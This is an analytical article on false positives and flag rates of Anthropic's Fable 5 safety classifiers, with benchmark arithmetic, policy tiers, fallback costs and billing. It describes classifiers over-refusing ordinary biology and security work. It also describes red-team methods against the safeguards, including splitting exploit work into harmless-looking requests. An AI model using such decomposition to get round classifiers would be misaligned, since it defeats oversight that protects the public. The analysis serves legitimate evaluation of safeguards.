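The unit of counting is a separate obstacle. A benchmark trial may consist of hundreds of calls, while Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 4.5 counts single queries. If each exchange has a probability p of a flag, and the exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n exchanges is

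P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Flag rate per exchange | 10 exchanges | 100 exchanges | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

At Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05%, someone who asks ten questions would almost never see a flag, while an agent that makes 1,000 calls would have about a 40% chance of at least one.

Agents also make the number of exchanges hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic compared how people produce blog posts and articles in its products, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. The agent carries out the remaining steps itself, so counting the user's prompts would make such a session look like one exchange.

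Differences in session length also change the weights. Suppose sensitive sessions are 3% of all sessions but average 100 calls, while other sessions average 10. Sensitive sessions then make up about 24% of calls. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the company's analysis labels as distinct tasks. Multiplying a subject's share of sessions by its flag rate per call would give a meaningless result.

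In practice, flags are not independent, although the table assumes they are. A session usually stays on one subject, so if one exchange is about viruses, the next probably is too. Flags cluster further when a classifier flags the same passage repeatedly, though fallback can suppress later flags.

FrontierBench shows how strongly flags on calls in the same trial can depend on each other. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in 26% of trials. If each trial had 50 calls and flags were independent, a rate of 0.6% per call would produce that result, and a flagged trial would average just over one flagged call. But Anthropic reported flags on 42% of calls. The flags must have been clustered, whether that figure is a share of all calls or only of those in flagged trials.

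When the risk varies from session to session, the formula overstates how many sessions contain a flag. Suppose that in 0.1% of 100-exchange sessions every exchange has a 50% chance of a flag, and that the other sessions have no risk at all. The average rate per exchange is still 0.05%, but only 0.1% of sessions contain a flag, compared with 4.9% under independence. If all sessions have the same length, the only certain limits are

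p ≤ P ≤ np

If a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges and each session has 100 exchanges, the share of sessions with at least one flag could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. The share is lowest when the flags are concentrated in a few sessions where every exchange is flagged, and highest when no session has more than one flag.

The same limits apply when converting a session rate to a rate per exchange. If every early Fable 5 session had contained 100 exchanges, a session rate of just under 5% could have meant a rate per exchange anywhere from about 0.05% to nearly 5%.

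### Changes in users and classifiers

Reweighting doesn't account for users changing what they ask in response to the classifier. Users who learn to rephrase their requests lower the flag rate on a subject, and those who take the work to another model lower the subject's share of traffic. The production rate then falls below the reweighted benchmark rate, even if the benchmark matched the original requests perfectly.

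Anthropic's usage data contain indirect evidence that people learn how to get what they want from a model. In the February 2026 sample, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still 3 to 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. Learning may not explain the whole gap, because Claude judged which conversations had succeeded and people who found the model useless had presumably left. But if experienced users also learn which wordings avoid flags, the flag rate will fall even if the classifier stays the same.

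Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to flags. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives changing traffic as one of two reasons that deployed safety classifiers often fail. The other is that a classifier applies the policy it learned in training, which may not be the policy the deployer wants. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) stresses that a classifier's output doesn't reveal a drop in accuracy, such as from 95% to 80%, so the developer may not find out until someone checks a sample of decisions days or weeks later.

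Leong built a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with a fixed reference sample. In artificial tests, it detected 86.8% of shifts, after about 40 requests on average. Most of those shifts were from harmless prompts to harmful ones, which should be easier to notice than a gradual change in what people ask. On mixed traffic like a real product's, the monitor's false alarms about shifts rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. A developer therefore needs to know its traffic mix even to detect that the mix has changed.

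Developers also change their classifiers. Anthropic changed the ones on its Fable models in July, August and September 2026, so the June session figure and the July and September benchmark counts may come from different versions. A conversion is valid only if the benchmark run and the traffic sample used the same version.

### The figures a conversion would need

Anthropic could make the conversion possible, and show how well it works, by publishing a small set of figures for each version of its classifiers. It would need to separate the apps, Claude Code and the API, because their traffic differs so much. For each, it would give:

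- every subject's share of sessions and of calls, for the model in question and not for all Claude models together;
- the share of each subject's sessions with at least one flag, and the share of its calls that the classifiers flagged;
- the typical number of calls per session, and the rule for counting calls after a fallback;
- flag rates on benchmark tasks, sorted into the same subjects.

A biologist could look up the traffic rate for biology without converting a benchmark rate. Benchmark rates would be useful for models whose developers publish no traffic data. If reweighting Anthropic's benchmark rates predicted its traffic rates well, outsiders could apply the method to another company's model with more confidence. If not, the size of the error would show how differently the classifiers treat benchmark tasks and real requests.

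Anthropic already has most of what it needs to report flag rates by subject. Its API returns a category with most classifier refusals, the Economic Index sorts traffic by task and product, and Clio can compute flag rates by cluster. But rates for very small clusters could expose individual users or organisations, and detailed rates might help an attacker find subjects where the classifiers rarely intervene. Rates for broad subjects such as virology or network defence would carry less of either risk and still be much more informative than one average.

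Independent researchers could do some of the counting. In a pilot programme, Anthropic analysed samples of its users' conversations for Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each sample contained about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, which is enough to estimate flag rates for fairly uncommon subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned virology, a sample would include about 250 virology conversations, and a measured flag rate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. METR's sample came from Claude Code and covered the weeks before and after a model release. Sampling before and after a classifier update in the same way could measure the update's effect. But the pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it would have missed many of the companies and laboratories where specialists work.

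## How many flags are mistakes

A flag rate measured on real traffic doesn't show how many of the flags were mistakes. Some people argue that attackers are rare, so nearly all flags must fall on harmless people. Others can reply that Anthropic blocks some subjects on purpose, so it may have intended to flag harmless people who ask about them. They can both be right about the same flags, because the first group counts any flag on a harmless person as a mistake, while the second counts only flags Anthropic didn't intend.

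### The effect of rare attackers

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the classifier's recall on them and φ its false positive rate. Every flag falls on either a harmful or a harmless request, so the flag rate F is

F = h·r + (1 − h)·φ

Suppose 0.01% of requests are harmful, the classifier catches 95% of them, and it flags 1% of all requests. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 95 of those. It flags 10,000 requests in total, so the other 9,905 flags, about 99%, are for harmless requests. The false positive rate is 9,905 out of 999,900 harmless requests, or just under 1%.

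The result depends almost entirely on the harmful share. These invented cases keep the flag rate at 1% and recall at 95%:

| Harmful share of requests | Flags on harmful requests, per million | Flags on harmless requests, per million | Share of flags on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,905 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,050 | 90.5% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 5,250 | 52.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

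Better recall would hardly change the top row. The share of flags that are correct is h·r/F, which can't exceed h/F because recall (r) can't exceed 100%. Suppose 0.01% of requests are harmful and a classifier flags 1% of requests. Even if it catches every harmful request, 99% of its flags are mistakes, and it can get below that percentage only by flagging fewer requests.

The Hacker News (2026) applies the same distinction to Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5. The fallbacks in under 5% of sessions include correct blocks, so the figure is an upper limit on total disruption, not the false positive rate. If the true figure was 4% and half of the flagged sessions were flagged correctly, then at least 2% of all sessions contained something the classifiers were meant to catch. Attackers are unlikely to account for one session in fifty, though professional biology or security work quite plausibly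 could.

Some evidence suggests that attackers are rare, at least in biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's review of conversations its contractors held without those filters. Claude Sonnet 5 searched every message the contractors had sent and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test it. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might be dual-use.

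That is one suspicious transcript per 2.1 million chats, and apparently none of the suspicious transcripts showed an attack. Contractors doing paid tasks aren't the general public, and Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful conversations. But if the true rate among ordinary users were a hundred times higher, it would be about 0.005%, half the harmful share in the first row of the table. Harmful requests in computer security are probably more common, since more people have the skills and motive to attempt a break-in than to build a biological weapon.

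Anthropic has also released performance figures for a working detector, which Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* summarises. After answering, Claude writes a short hidden assessment of whether the conversation was harmful. On Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. If 0.01% of conversations are harmful, a million conversations would produce at most 94 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

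Anthropic can tolerate these errors because the assessments only pick out conversations for later review. A wrong flag means some extra checking, and the user never notices. A blocking classifier with the same error rate would interrupt 1% of harmless conversations. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower it.

### Errors and deliberate blocks

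The arithmetic treats every request as harmful or harmless, but Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort requests by type of work, because a request's text rarely reveals who is asking or why. A flag can therefore be a correct block, which stops an attacker; a classifier error, which stops a request Anthropic wanted to allow; or a policy block, which stops a legitimate user doing work that Anthropic blocks for everyone.

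For computer security, Anthropic has published its intentions in some detail, dividing requests to Fable 5 into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), exploit development | Block it until there are better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
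| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, responding to a break-in, studying how malware works | Allow it, and regard any blocks as likely false positives |

By this standard, flagging a debugging request is an error, while flagging a penetration tester's request is a policy block. The low-risk tier is harder to classify. Anthropic deliberately blocks much of it as a safety margin to keep more dangerous requests from getting through, though it doesn't consider the work highly concerning. When the classifier blocks a programmer's request in this margin, it is working as designed, but the programmer still loses an answer that Anthropic would have preferred to give.

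The share of flags that are correct can depend heavily on how "correct" is defined, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without its definition. Suppose the same classifier has a 1% flag rate and 95% recall, and that 0.8% of requests fall in tiers that Anthropic wants to block while only 0.01% come from attackers. If a flag is correct whenever the request falls in one of those tiers, 76% of the flags are correct. If it is correct only when the request comes from an attacker, fewer than 1% are.

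Some of the lines between tiers are also very fine. Anthropic prohibits debugging malware but treats taking it apart to understand it as benign, though both tasks may start with the same file and a similar question. Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. The classifier has to decide before anyone knows how hard the flaw was to find. As other models improve, flagging the same request can go from correct to mistaken within months.

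One argument for the safety margin is that an attacker can break a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. In ten of its sessions, the testers split the job into defensive or educational requests that the policy allows and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. A reviewer who saw one request at a time would have called each one harmless. Four of those sessions eventually produced an exploit, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

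Anthropic judged that this didn't matter much because it expects weaker models to produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, a margin wide enough to stop those ten sessions would have blocked a lot of ordinary defensive work while adding very little protection.

In biology the launch policy was broader and simpler. Anthropic has since written that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The classifier was therefore supposed to catch even harmless questions like "What is protein?", which triggered a fallback when Understanding AI's author asked it. Any error was in where Anthropic had set the boundary, and Anthropic itself calls such cases false positives.

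### A test on harmless exam questions

An outside test shows how the wide boundary worked in practice. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated and unsigned report, describes putting 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The questions came from the MMLU exam benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. All were ordinary academic questions, so every block counts as a false positive in the plain sense. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same set-up.

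| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one on why tall giraffes survive when their environment changes and one on how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. No reasonable policy would be meant to block these questions. The virology flags are more debatable, since Anthropic treats virology as dual-use and still blocks much of it. Excluding virology, 32 of the 43 flags (74%) were on ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine.

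The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than the report implies that the classifier can't distinguish a mention of biology from research. The overall rate of 36% also means little, because it depends on which subjects the author chose. The difference between biology and mathematics, however, is far too large to be chance.

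The result for computer security fits Anthropic's tiers, which list education and certifications as benign. But with only 15 questions, the true block rate could be as high as about 22%. The questions also test concepts and don't ask for code, so we can't infer much from them about the programmers who complained in July.

### What the over-refusal tables measure

System cards do contain a test that looks like an answer to this section's question. Anthropic gives its models prompts that touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and reports the share that the model declines. It calls this the over-refusal rate. In July's Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports these figures:

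| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered there |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

According to the API column, Fable 5 refuses about one in 10,000 harmless requests, the lowest rate in the table. But its classifiers intervened in 26% of FrontierBench trials, compared with 4% for Opus 5.

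The two measurements are compatible because the table leaves out the classifiers. Anthropic says its Opus 5 results show the model's behaviour without the additional safeguards it applies in production, such as real-time probes. That statement covers only Opus 5, but the same seems to be true of the Fable 5 row. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, yet their rates are almost the same, at 0.01% and 0.03%, with overlapping margins of error. If Fable 5's classifiers had been on, and the prompts had included even a few harmless biology questions, its rate should have been well above Mythos 5's.

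By September Anthropic had removed the ambiguity. The Fable 5.1 card states that Anthropic ran these tests without production safeguards, so the names "Fable 5.1" and "Mythos 5.1" are interchangeable there except in results for Claude.ai.

The Claude.ai column also reflects the effect of the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its own apps. Fable 5 declined about fifty times as many harmless prompts with those instructions as without them, but it still answered more than 99% of the harmless ones.

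The tables are good evidence that Anthropic has trained its models not to refuse sensitive questions needlessly. They don't measure how often a Fable 5 user's harmless questions will go unanswered, because the test left out the classifiers, which cause most of these failures. Fable 5 looks like the least obstructive model in this table, but a biology teacher who chose it on that basis in late July would have been badly misled.

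Researchers have used public sets of prompts for the same purpose for some years. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used one called OR-Bench in 2025 to limit how many false positives their classifiers added. Running such a set on the model alone gives another over-refusal table, but running it on the product that customers use also counts the classifiers' mistakes. Publishing both results would show how many of the refusals the classifiers had added.

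### Block rates on real security traffic

The Opus 5 card's chapter on computer security contains a much better test, which has three parts. Anthropic uses a language model to sort real traffic into defensive and harmful work, then compares how often each model's safeguards block each kind.

- **Vulnerability finding.** Anthropic sampled traffic in which people searched for software flaws, using the probes that monitor its models. It reported searches in source code and searches in compiled programs separately.
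- **Defensive coding.** Anthropic took a general mixture of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. These include secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins.
- **Harmful work.** Anthropic compiled examples from the prohibited and high-risk tiers and measured recall.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Fable 5.1 in September. The bars in its charts show the rates, but the accompanying text describes the results only in words:

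| | Opus 5, compared with Fable 5 | Fable 5.1, compared with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on source-code searches | Significantly fewer | Fewer, about level with Opus 5 |
| Blocks on defensive coding | Significantly fewer | Significantly fewer, but more than Opus 5 |
| Recall on harmful work | Nearly the same | Near-complete |

This design avoids several of the problems that make other flag rates hard to interpret. Each model's safeguards are tested on the same kinds of work, so a difference in block rates can't come from one model having more biologists among its users. The results also include recall as well as mistakes, so readers can see whether a developer cut false positives just by blocking less. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's safeguards block far less defensive work than Fable 5's with almost no loss of recall, which means that many of Fable 5's blocks on defenders added very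 little safety.

Calculating the share of blocks that are mistakes also requires knowing how common each kind of work is, and that figure is missing. If defensive sessions are 20 times as common as harmful ones, and a classifier blocks 5% of defensive sessions and 95% of harmful ones, slightly more than half of its blocks will be mistakes. If it blocked only 1% of defensive sessions, about 17% of its blocks would be mistakes. Only Anthropic has the logs needed to calculate the actual share.

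The sampling also has a weakness, because Anthropic used its own probes to find the vulnerability-finding traffic and so left out any sessions the probes missed. Suppose 100 sessions involve searching compiled programs for flaws, and the probes detect 80 of them. If the safeguards block 76 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20, Anthropic would measure a block rate of 95% when the true rate was 81%. The gap could be large, because a session that one probe misses may well be the kind that another misses.

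For harmless traffic, the bias may be in the opposite direction, and Anthropic's figures could overstate how often the safeguards interrupt defenders. The source-code searches that a probe flags presumably look more suspicious than typical searches, so the safeguards would block them more often.

The grading worries me more than the sampling would in most studies of this kind — but the concern can be stated simply.

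A language model, presumably one of Anthropic's own, labelled which sessions were defensive by applying the same policy that Anthropic trains its classifiers on. If the model and the classifier mislabel a kind of request in the same way, the mistaken block will be counted as correct. Anthropic doesn't mention checking the labels against the judgement of human security workers.

The defensive-coding test also keeps only sessions that the grader considered purely defensive, but real security work is often mixed. A session in which someone patches a server and then writes a small exploit to confirm that the patch holds would be excluded, and one would expect the most disputed flags in sessions like that. The sample comes from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, who may have asked for easier things than Fable 5's users do.

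Anthropic hires outsiders to test whether they can get harmful answers past its classifiers, not how often the classifiers block legitimate work. Besides Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1, and Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful and dual-use queries. Anthropic could also pay security professionals to bring their normal work to the model and record every wrong block, which would cost little by comparison.

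### How the boundary moved

Anthropic moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests several times between June and September 2026. Some changes made the classifiers more accurate, and others changed what they were supposed to catch.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Launch with almost all biology blocked and the widest safety margin so far in cybersecurity |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | New cybersecurity classifier, with more flags on harmless coding |
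| 24 July | Opus 5 | Launch with vulnerability searches in source code allowed |
| August | Fable 5 | Retrained biology classifier, with everyday health and educational questions exempted |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Launch with source-code searches allowed and a more precise cybersecurity classifier |

Anthropic openly says it put coverage before precision at launch. It wrote in August that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends that choice. He argues that Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have released Fable 5 at all, so in practice users would have been moved to Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%. This is a good reason to launch with an imprecise classifier, but it doesn't make the flags more accurate, and thezvi agrees that Anthropic should work towards reducing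 the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%.

Judging by Anthropic's own account, the July change is harder to defend on safety grounds. When Anthropic checked the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained the new classifier to block the technique, at a time when US export controls were keeping Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic may have had to accept the extra flags to get the model back, but by its reasoning they stopped little that was dangerous.

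Anthropic reports that, in a test of finding flaws in open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. From 24 July, customers could therefore use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws almost as well as Fable 5 could without its safeguards. Fable 5's block on the same searches then did little to reduce risk, since Anthropic itself rates flaws as low-risk if other available models can find them. Anthropic lifted the block for Fable 5.1 about five weeks later.

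The August update is the best available clue to how many biology flags had been mistakes. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If the classifier caught all such research both before and after the update, the fallbacks that disappeared were on requests that Anthropic now wanted to allow. In that case, at least about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were mistakes by the August policy, and some of the remaining 15% may have been too.

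That estimate depends on what the 85% is a percentage of, and Anthropic's descriptions vary. In September, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. If the figure covers only benign requests, we can't use it to work out what share of the flags were on benign requests. For example, if 40 of 100 biology fallbacks were on benign requests, an 85% cut in those 40 would remove 34 and leave 66 fallbacks in total.

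The August wording, which refers to all biology-related fallbacks, is the more natural basis for the estimate. It also fits the exam test, where most flags fell on ordinary coursework. Most of Fable 5's biology flags at launch seem to have been mistakes by the standard Anthropic later adopted, though the exact share is much less certain.

The September figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic says in one place that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two figures are equivalent only if nearly all the interventions had been false positives, or if correct blocks also fell by 60%. Suppose 30 of every 100 interventions were correct and remained. A 60% cut in false positives would then remove 42 of the 100 interventions, while a 60% cut in interventions would require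 removing 60 of the 70 false positives, or 86%.

The 60% also includes flags on vulnerability searches, which Anthropic now allows. Some of those flags were deliberate blocks under the July policy, so they are false positives only under the September policy.

The flags that remain are increasingly ones that Anthropic intends. Fable 5.1 still routes requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and life-sciences research to Opus models. If 15 of every 100 biology fallbacks seen at launch remain, and all 15 involve professional research, none would be an error under Anthropic's policy, even though all 15 could come from legitimate scientists.

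## What a flag costs the user

A high flag rate may not matter much, mainly because flagged requests can fall back to another model. When a classifier flags a Fable 5 request in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers it. Both models are strong, but the gap between them is small on some tasks and large on others. A flag can also delay the answer and cost money, and developers who haven't set up fallback get no answer.

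The models perform similarly on everyday work. In June, Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1932 on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks, and Opus 4.8 had 1890. That 42-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time. Anthropic reported a much wider gap on the Diamond set of FrontierCode, a benchmark built from changes to open-source software, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. A flag on a routine memo therefore makes little difference to the quality of the work, while a flag on a hard engineering problem could halve the chance of success.

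### The loss on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the cleanest test of how flags affect performance, because Anthropic ran Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on it with the same harness and the same "high" effort setting. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Flags on 20.9% of Fable 5's trials thus removed 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

That is more than one would expect. Suppose the flagged trials were a random fifth of the total, and that Opus 4.8 did as well on them as on the whole benchmark. Fable 5 would then have scored

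0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

Its actual score was 2.6 points lower, or about 12 trials out of 445.

The shortfall looks larger per flagged trial. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in unflagged trials, the whole 3.7-point difference between them came from the flagged ones. A flag would then have lowered the success rate in those trials by 3.7 / 0.209 = 17.7 points, although Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the full benchmark.

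One possible explanation is that the classifiers flagged tasks where Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by more than usual. It would have to trail by 17.7 points on the flagged tasks and by only about 2 points on the rest. This is plausible, since Anthropic aims its classifiers at subjects where it considers the stronger model unusually capable. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain the difference, because tasks that are equally hard for both models would lower both scores and leave the difference unchanged.

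The handover may also hurt the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus models can't read Fable 5's earlier reasoning, so the servers drop it. An agent that takes over halfway through a task sees the commands and their results without the plan behind them. But it also starts with whatever Fable 5 has already got right, so the handover could help too. Anthropic doesn't report how trials flagged early compared with trials flagged late.

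The 2.6-point shortfall could also be due to chance. If every trial is treated as independent, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the shortfall is not much more than one standard error. Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks usually vary somewhat less than this calculation assumes, because many tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail. Even so, the shortfall is weak evidence that a flag lowers performance by more than the ordinary difference between the models.

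Other benchmarks from the same system card show hardly any loss. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. Anthropic gives no flag counts for either benchmark, so the classifiers may rarely have intervened, or Opus 4.8 may have done nearly as well when they did.

### The loss on FrontierBench

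On FrontierBench, Fable 5 scored 33.7%, Opus 5 44.4% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. The classifiers intervened in 26% of Fable 5's trials and 4% of Opus 5's. That difference may explain why Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5, a cheaper class of model, but these figures alone don't show that it does.

If the flagged trials scored 18.7%, like Opus 4.8, the unflagged ones must have averaged:

- **Fable 5:** (33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) / 0.74 = 39.0%
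- **Opus 5:** (44.4 − 0.04 × 18.7) / 0.96 = 45.5%

The gap between the two models shrinks from 10.7 points to 6.5, so on this assumption flags account for about 40% of the original gap. Opus 5 seems to have done better even where no classifier intervened.

The 40% estimate depends heavily on how the flagged trials went. If they had all failed, the unflagged averages would be 45.5% for Fable 5 and 46.3% for Opus 5, and flags would explain nearly the whole gap. But if flagged trials had succeeded as often as unflagged ones, flags would explain none of it. The Terminal-Bench result is weak evidence that flagged trials do worse than Opus 4.8's average, in which case the estimate is too low.

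The unflagged averages also cover different tasks. Fable 5's leaves out about a quarter of the trials, probably including many in computational biology, while Opus 5's leaves out very few. Fable 5's 39.0% would overstate its performance if the missing tasks were harder than the rest and understate it if they were easier. The remaining 6.5-point difference has a standard error of roughly 4 points, assuming Fable 5 also made five attempts per task, so chance could explain part of it.

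Fable 5 ran at max effort and Opus 5 at xhigh, but the difference probably matters little here, because Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 43% at max. With that score and the same flag rate, the unflagged gap would be 5 points. Opus 4.8's effort setting could matter more. Opus 5's score rose from 25% at low effort to 39% at high, and Anthropic doesn't give the setting behind Opus 4.8's 18.7% or the one it used after a fallback.

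Harbor's separate runs give a similar result. Fable 5 scored 33.8%, Opus 5 scored 43.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%. If the classifiers had intervened equally often in those runs, the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 would shrink from 9.5 points to about 6.

### The choice of fallback model

How a flag affects the user depends on which model takes over. Anthropic has changed that model for some subjects, and flagged biology requests on Fable 5 now go to Opus 5. If Opus 5 had also taken Fable 5's flagged FrontierBench trials and scored its usual 44.4% on them, Fable 5's total would have been about 40% instead of 33.7%, and a flag would have helped on average.

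Falling back to Opus 5 matters more as Fable improves. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. In September Anthropic reported 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark. By this measure, a scientist whose request fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 5 lost nothing, but one whose request falls back from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5 could get an answer from a model that scores about 46 points lower.

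Fallbacks of this kind now seem to be rare on that benchmark. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, only 0.7 points more than Fable 5.2, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. If flagged trials score 46 points lower on average, a 0.7-point gap means about 1.5% of trials were flagged. The true share could be several times higher, because each model's score on this benchmark had a standard error of about 4 points in September. Two months earlier, the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 5.1 points, with Mythos 5.1 at 60.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%.

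Security workers have gained less, because cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity would account for about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 and about two-thirds on Fable 5.2. Most flagged Fable 5.2 users would then get Opus 4.8, the weaker of the two substitutes.

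### Fallback compared with a plain refusal

The benchmark scores also show what users would lose if Anthropic simply refused flagged requests. For Fable 5's unflagged trials, the estimates below use Mythos 5's score on Terminal-Bench and the 39.0% calculated above on FrontierBench.

| Fable 5's score | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierBench v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without any flags (estimate) | 88.0% | 39.0% |
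| With flags and fallback (measured) | 84.3% | 33.7% |
| With flags and no fallback (estimate) | 69.6% | 28.8% |

Fallback recovered about 80% of the loss on Terminal-Bench and a little under half on FrontierBench. It recovered less on FrontierBench because Opus 4.8 fails most of those tasks, so fallback helps least with the difficult work that people are most likely to want Fable 5 for.

A benchmark scores only the final result. A person who gets a poor answer from the fallback model can rephrase the question, correct the mistake or do that part by hand. These fixes reduce the loss of quality but take time, which no published score includes.

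A mistaken flag can also affect later answers, because the API generally keeps the conversation on the fallback model for about an hour. If a programmer's third request is wrongly flagged, Opus 4.8 might answer the next forty requests too.

### Billing

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for a Fable 5 request that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for such blocks in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, at the normal rate for the model that declined. Such blocks in cybersecurity are still free. When a classifier in any category stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for the output so far.

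Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a laboratory that sends it a new 100,000-token document and gets a biology refusal pays $1 for an empty reply.

Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose categories where it measures few false positives. But a category with few requests could have few false positives even if half its flags were wrong. Anthropic's count may also leave out legitimate scientists whose work it blocks on purpose, though it charges them too. The exemption for cybersecurity suggests that cybersecurity still produces more false positives.

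Retrying on another model also adds to the cost of a long conversation. Anthropic caches the text that a model has already processed, and reading from the cache costs 10% of the normal input price. Each model needs its own cache, so the fallback model has to process the whole conversation again and write it to a new cache, at 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price depending on how long the cache lasts.

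A fallback credit cancels most of this cost. Anthropic's servers apply it automatically if they handle the fallback, and so does Anthropic's software kit for developers. For customers who write their own retry, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that the refusal comes with a token, a code that stands for the credit. The customer's software sends the code back with the retry, and Anthropic charges for the conversation as if it had been on the fallback model from the start.

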